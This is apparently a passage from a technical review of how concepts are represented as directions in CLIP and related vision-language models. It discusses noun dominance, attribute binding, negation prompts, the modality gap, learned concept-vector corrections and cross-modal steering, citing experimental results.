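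A text difference taken from a single noun therefore carries some of that noun into a sensitivity score or an erasure. Averaging over n nouns reduces an idiom's contribution to 1/n of its size but doesn't remove it. Trager and colleagues tested a similar average against unwanted associations. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds, they prefixed each bird prompt with each of several background descriptions and averaged the embeddings. This raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45.3% to 64.6%. On photographs of faces, averaging over prompts for men and women raised accuracy at recognising hair colour from 72.8% to 83.9% for the worst group, although overall accuracy fell by 2 points. The same treatment might take some of the gender out of "doctor", but it can only help with associations the analyst has thought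 to list.

### Nouns that dominate other properties

Labels that all describe a photograph correctly can still score differently. *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work in which "goldfish" dominates the embedding of a picture, although other labels also describe important things in it.

This is mainly a problem for ordering predicates. RIVAL10's 18 attributes include nouns such as "wheels" and "tail" and adjectives such as "metallic" and "wet", and an ordering between a noun and an adjective may partly reflect how strongly CLIP represents each kind of word. "Metallic > tail", one of the few failed truck orderings that didn't involve "text", requires an adjective to score higher than a noun. One case is weak evidence, but an analyst could compare how often mixed orderings fail with how often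 orderings between two nouns do.

Oldfield and colleagues tried to separate the kinds of word. They embedded about 141,000 nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs from WordNet, a lexical database. With the embeddings of word class i as the columns of X_i, they looked for a set of perpendicular directions W along which that class has large values and the others have small ones:

$$W_i=\arg\max_{W^{\top}W=I}\;(1-\lambda)\|W^{\top}X_i\|_F^2-\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\|W^{\top}X_j\|_F^2$$

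The weight λ, set to 0.5, controls how much the other classes count against a direction. The best directions are the leading eigenvectors of a single matrix, so the method needs no iterative training. CLIP's embeddings have unit length, so they lie on a sphere. Oldfield and colleagues computed these directions on a flat approximation to that sphere, relative to the average embedding.

Projecting images onto the noun subspace improved zero-shot classification on 14 of 15 datasets. The exception was flowers, where accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Most gains were small, such as 56.5% to 57.8% on ImageNet, but accuracy on facial expressions rose from 37.8% to 44.7%. The subspace kept 500 of the 512 dimensions in this version of CLIP, so the projection discarded very little. This limits the damage it can do, but it also means that the noun subspace still contains most of what adjectives express.

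The choice of origin mattered more than the word classes. When Oldfield and colleagues used ordinary linear subspaces without moving the origin to the average embedding, ImageNet accuracy dropped to 39.4%. Concept erasure on uncentred embeddings can therefore do far more harm than you would expect from the number of dimensions removed.

They tested erasure only on images. An image generator drew a person when they removed the adjective subspace from an artist's name, and produced artwork in the artist's style when they removed the noun subspace instead. They acknowledge that the method can't separate two meanings of a word that are the same part of speech, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine. They didn't apply it to orderings, where comparing nouns only with nouns would be a simpler precaution.

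### Attributes attached to the wrong object

Additive phrases are convenient for an analyst, but they can't record which attribute belongs to which object. If a caption were the plain sum of its words' vectors, then

$$E_{\mathrm{txt}}(\text{red cube and blue sphere})=u_0+u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}}=E_{\mathrm{txt}}(\text{blue cube and red sphere})$$

When CLIP matches images with captions, it behaves almost as if it ignored which attribute belongs to which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested it on computer-generated scenes with two objects, and it did little better than chance at picking the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped.

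They then looked for the missing information within each kind of embedding. For each object they trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads one property from an embedding, to name the object's attribute from images alone or captions alone. The test scenes contained combinations of attribute and object that the probe had not seen in training. The probes were nearly always right:

| Dataset | Choosing the right caption | Image probe | Text probe | Choosing the right caption, with linear map |
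|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. These scores are a stricter baseline than random guessing, which would give 0.12 or 0.25. The image result is well above this baseline. The perfect text score is also above it, but is less striking than it looks.

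The image probes and text probes used different directions. Their weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20, so the direction that separates "red cube" from "blue cube" in captions is almost perpendicular to the one that does so in images. Koishigarina and colleagues fitted a matrix A to the text embeddings, training it to prefer correct captions to swapped ones, and compared images with texts by

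$$g(x)\cdot A\,E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t)$$

This raised the cosine between the probes to 0.65–0.78 and nearly solved the caption test (last column). The gains were smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on an attribute benchmark rose from 0.63 to 0.69 and single-object classification became slightly worse.

The flaw affects any operation that uses a concept naming both an attribute and its object. For an image of a truck with a red cab and black wheels, a "red wheels" direction may respond strongly because the image contains both red and wheels. An ordering could then wrongly put "red wheels" first, and erasing "red wheels" could remove the cab's colour. Single-word concepts avoid this problem. Because the correction is linear, an analyst could replace the direction c with Ac for compound concepts in any of the methods. Koishigarina and colleagues tested the correction only for matching and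 classification.

Later papers disagree about how far such a repair can go. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) confirms that CLIP's embeddings contain a separate component for each object, but finds that the function from concepts to these components is too complex for a simple neural network to learn. An analyst therefore can't expect to build the component for "red cube" from vectors for "red" and "cube". This is consistent with the success of the probes, because Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate probe for each object and tested new combinations, not new objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) goes further and argues formally that no space of unit-length vectors like CLIP's can correctly represent concepts, attributes and compositions all at once.

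Two other papers look for the pairing of attribute and object outside the final text embedding. *TIE* (2026) found that cosine similarities and distances overlap heavily for related and unrelated pairs, while attention between the two words in the text encoder's first layer indicates which belong together. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) moves each object's vector towards its own attribute and away from the others, using differences between short phrases and a blank text, and then matches individual words with patches of the image. Both methods need information that a single concept direction doesn't contain, so neither can be used directly in a sensitivity test or an erasure.

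### Prompts that say "without"

CLIP often ignores words like "without", so "an object without stripes" may not work as the opposite of "a striped object". Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, searched 25,000 photographs with 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". In 44.9% of cases, a multimodal language model judged that CLIP's top result both fitted the rest of the query and left out the excluded thing.

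They then asked whether CLIP's text encoder has a direction for negation. They took 4,000 captions, had a language model negate each one in varied wording, and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's internal state to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. By the fourth layer, accuracy on held-out captions was at least 99% in all three CLIP models. This shows that the encoder carries information about negation, but that information could be only that the caption contains a word like "no" or "not". Repeating the test on an encoder with random weights would help to show whether the encoder represents negation itself or only the presence of such words.

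The better evidence comes from changing the encoder's state. With h for that state at one layer and n for the classifier's weights scaled to length one, Sammani and colleagues replaced h by

$$h'=(1-\alpha)h+\alpha\|h\|\,n$$

at every layer, with α = 0.13. The share of queries whose top result passed rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. A version of CLIP retrained on 12 million images with negated captions reached 53.1%. With two smaller judge models the retrained version came out slightly ahead, so the two are about equal. The paper also reports a rise from 0.60 to 0.80 on unusual scenes, but that test had only ten queries, so the gain amounts to two of them.

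The result doesn't supply a "not" vector that an analyst could add to a concept direction. Suppose someone adds a fixed vector n to the final text embedding t. The score of an image u becomes

$$u\cdot(t+n)=u\cdot t+u\cdot n$$

and the last term is the same whatever the query excludes. It can't lower the score of fridges for "a kitchen with no fridge" and of pedestrians for "a street with no pedestrians". Steering inside the encoder can do so because the later layers combine the added signal with the other words. To get a negated concept direction this way, the analyst would have to run the steered encoder separately for each prompt.

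Subtracting a "without" prompt can be worse than subtracting nothing. Suppose the first number of an embedding stands for stripes, the second for wording that signals negation and the third for being a photo of an object. "An object with stripes" might be at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "an object without stripes" at (0.5, 0.4, 0.77), because the second prompt also mentions stripes. Their difference is (0.1, −0.4, 0.03), or about (0.24, −0.97, 0.07) at length one. Most of the stripes component has cancelled, and the direction mainly represents the absence of negation. A change of 0.12 in the second number of an image embedding, whatever its cause, would affect the score about as much as a change of 0.5 in the first.

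This would distort sensitivities and rankings, and erasing the direction would leave the stripes mostly in place. CounTEX avoids the problem by using a neutral prompt that doesn't mention the concept. A positive opposite, such as "young person" for "old person", also avoids it. Ordering predicates are safe too, because when a Con_spec rule contains "not", the program applies it to the result of a comparison, so CLIP doesn't have to process the word.

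### Raw text vectors and learned corrections

Despite the modality gap between image and text embeddings, differences between image embeddings may still match differences between text embeddings. Trager and colleagues tested this by using five photographs of a garment to search for images of it that fit a description, such as "a person wearing my shirt sitting on a couch". They started from the text embedding of "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", added the average embedding of the five photographs, and subtracted the average embedding of shirts in general. The mean reciprocal rank was 37.0, where 100 means the right image always comes first. It was 22.1 without the subtraction and 17.6 with text alone.

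So adding a difference between image embeddings to a text embedding works well, but adding a whole image embedding contributes much less. The subtraction removes both the offset between the two regions and "shirt", which the sentence already mentions. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

A larger test of raw text vectors comes from Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. Their method, EZPC, rewrites CLIP's class scores as a sum over thousands of concepts. With x for an image embedding, t_k for the text embedding of class k and a_j for the vector of concept j, the score is

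$$s_k(x)=\sum_{j}(x\cdot a_j)(t_k\cdot a_j)$$

A concept contributes a lot when the vectors for both the image and the class name point along the concept's direction. Training starts from CLIP's text vectors for the concepts and adjusts them, with penalties for moving away from the original vectors and for departing from CLIP's own class probabilities.

With the original text vectors, the method did no better than assigning every picture to the same one of the training classes. Ozdemir and colleagues split ImageNet-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing on new classes, and accuracy was 1.3% on the 80 and zero on the 20. The likely reason is that the concept vectors share a large common part, as their average pairwise cosine of 0.69 suggests. This part enters every term of the sum and favours whichever class name has most of it. Mean-centring would remove it, but Ozdemir and colleagues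 don't report trying that.

After training, the harmonic mean of accuracy on old and new classes was 0.682, compared with 0.693 for CLIP itself. SpLiCE, which does centre its vectors, scored 0.389 with nothing erased. This is another reason for caution about predictions that change after erasure with SpLiCE.

The learned vectors had an average cosine of 0.65 with the text vectors they started from, ranging from 0.56 to 0.82. Ozdemir and colleagues read this as evidence that each concept kept its meaning. But different concepts in the original set had an average cosine of 0.69 with each other, so a learned vector was, on average, no closer to its own original than two different concepts were to each other. A useful check would be to centre both sets of vectors and count how many learned vectors are closest to their own original.

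The 0.65 figure also doesn't measure how wrong CLIP's text vectors were, because training rewarded vectors that reproduce class scores and used no labels for which concepts an image shows. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave the class scores 100 times more weight, accuracy rose slightly and unrelated concepts began to appear in the explanations. Even at the normal weight, the explanation for a picture of the sea included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", neither of which was visible. Part and attribute scores therefore still tend to follow the class after the correction.

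They also tested the concepts' importance by removing their contributions to the predicted class. Removing the ten largest changed the prediction for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. Much of this difference follows from arithmetic, since removing the ten largest terms from a sum lowers it more than removing ten arbitrary ones. The test also applies to EZPC's scores, which matched CLIP's prediction for 93% of images on ImageNet-100 and 72% on the full ImageNet.

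A constant offset between the regions mainly harms operations that use raw concept vectors together, such as ordering two concepts or rebuilding an embedding before erasing part of it. Researchers have tested mean-centring and EZPC's correction mainly by how well they preserve classification. Neither test shows that the corrected direction for "wheels" represents visible wheels.

### Steering directions shared by text and image generation

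*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a direction found in text can change the images that UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid generate. Each of these models generates both words and pictures with one shared network. CLIP has two separate encoders, so the results can't be carried over to it without a new test.

For each of eight concepts, Zeng and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences between the model's internal states to get a text vector. They made an image vector from pairs of pictures, produced by generating an image and editing it towards each extreme. They then added each vector to the model's states as it generated text or pictures, and a language model judged whether the output had moved towards the concept. In UniAR's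 middle layers, text vectors had 84% of the effect of image vectors on pictures, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors on writing.

Across the three models, emotion transferred almost fully both from text to images and from images to text. Size transferred well from text to images but poorly from images to text, and left versus right hardly transferred at all.

UniAR's internal states also have a modality gap. The average state for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. Even so, the happy-sad direction from text had a cosine of 0.47 with the one from images. The highest cosine for any concept was 0.60, while random directions would stay within about 0.03 of zero. Text differences in CLIP also rely on directions being partly parallel across the gap. In UniAR, the cosine correlated only moderately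 with how well steering transferred, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

Steering also made unintended content visible. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from English sentences and their French translations, which differ only in language. Adding it during image generation produced mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and a vintage car, and made people look more feminine. A vector for formal versus colloquial wording changed clothes and rooms. Sensitivity scores computed from these vectors would have been labelled "French" or "formal", without showing this other content.

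Another way to inspect a text vector is to search for an image that matches it. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images. They adjusted the pixels of a grey picture until the model's internal representation of it matched the vector for a word such as "Jupiter". They first subtracted the average vector of 100 other words, because otherwise a component common to all words dominates the cosine similarity. Even when the pictures were made using the first layer, a separate model that was told the category recognised more than half of the animals. A failed picture is inconclusive, since the search may have missed a better one. But if a similar search on CLIP's "wheels" vector kept producing whole trucks, an analyst would know to check the direction before using it to explain a classifier.
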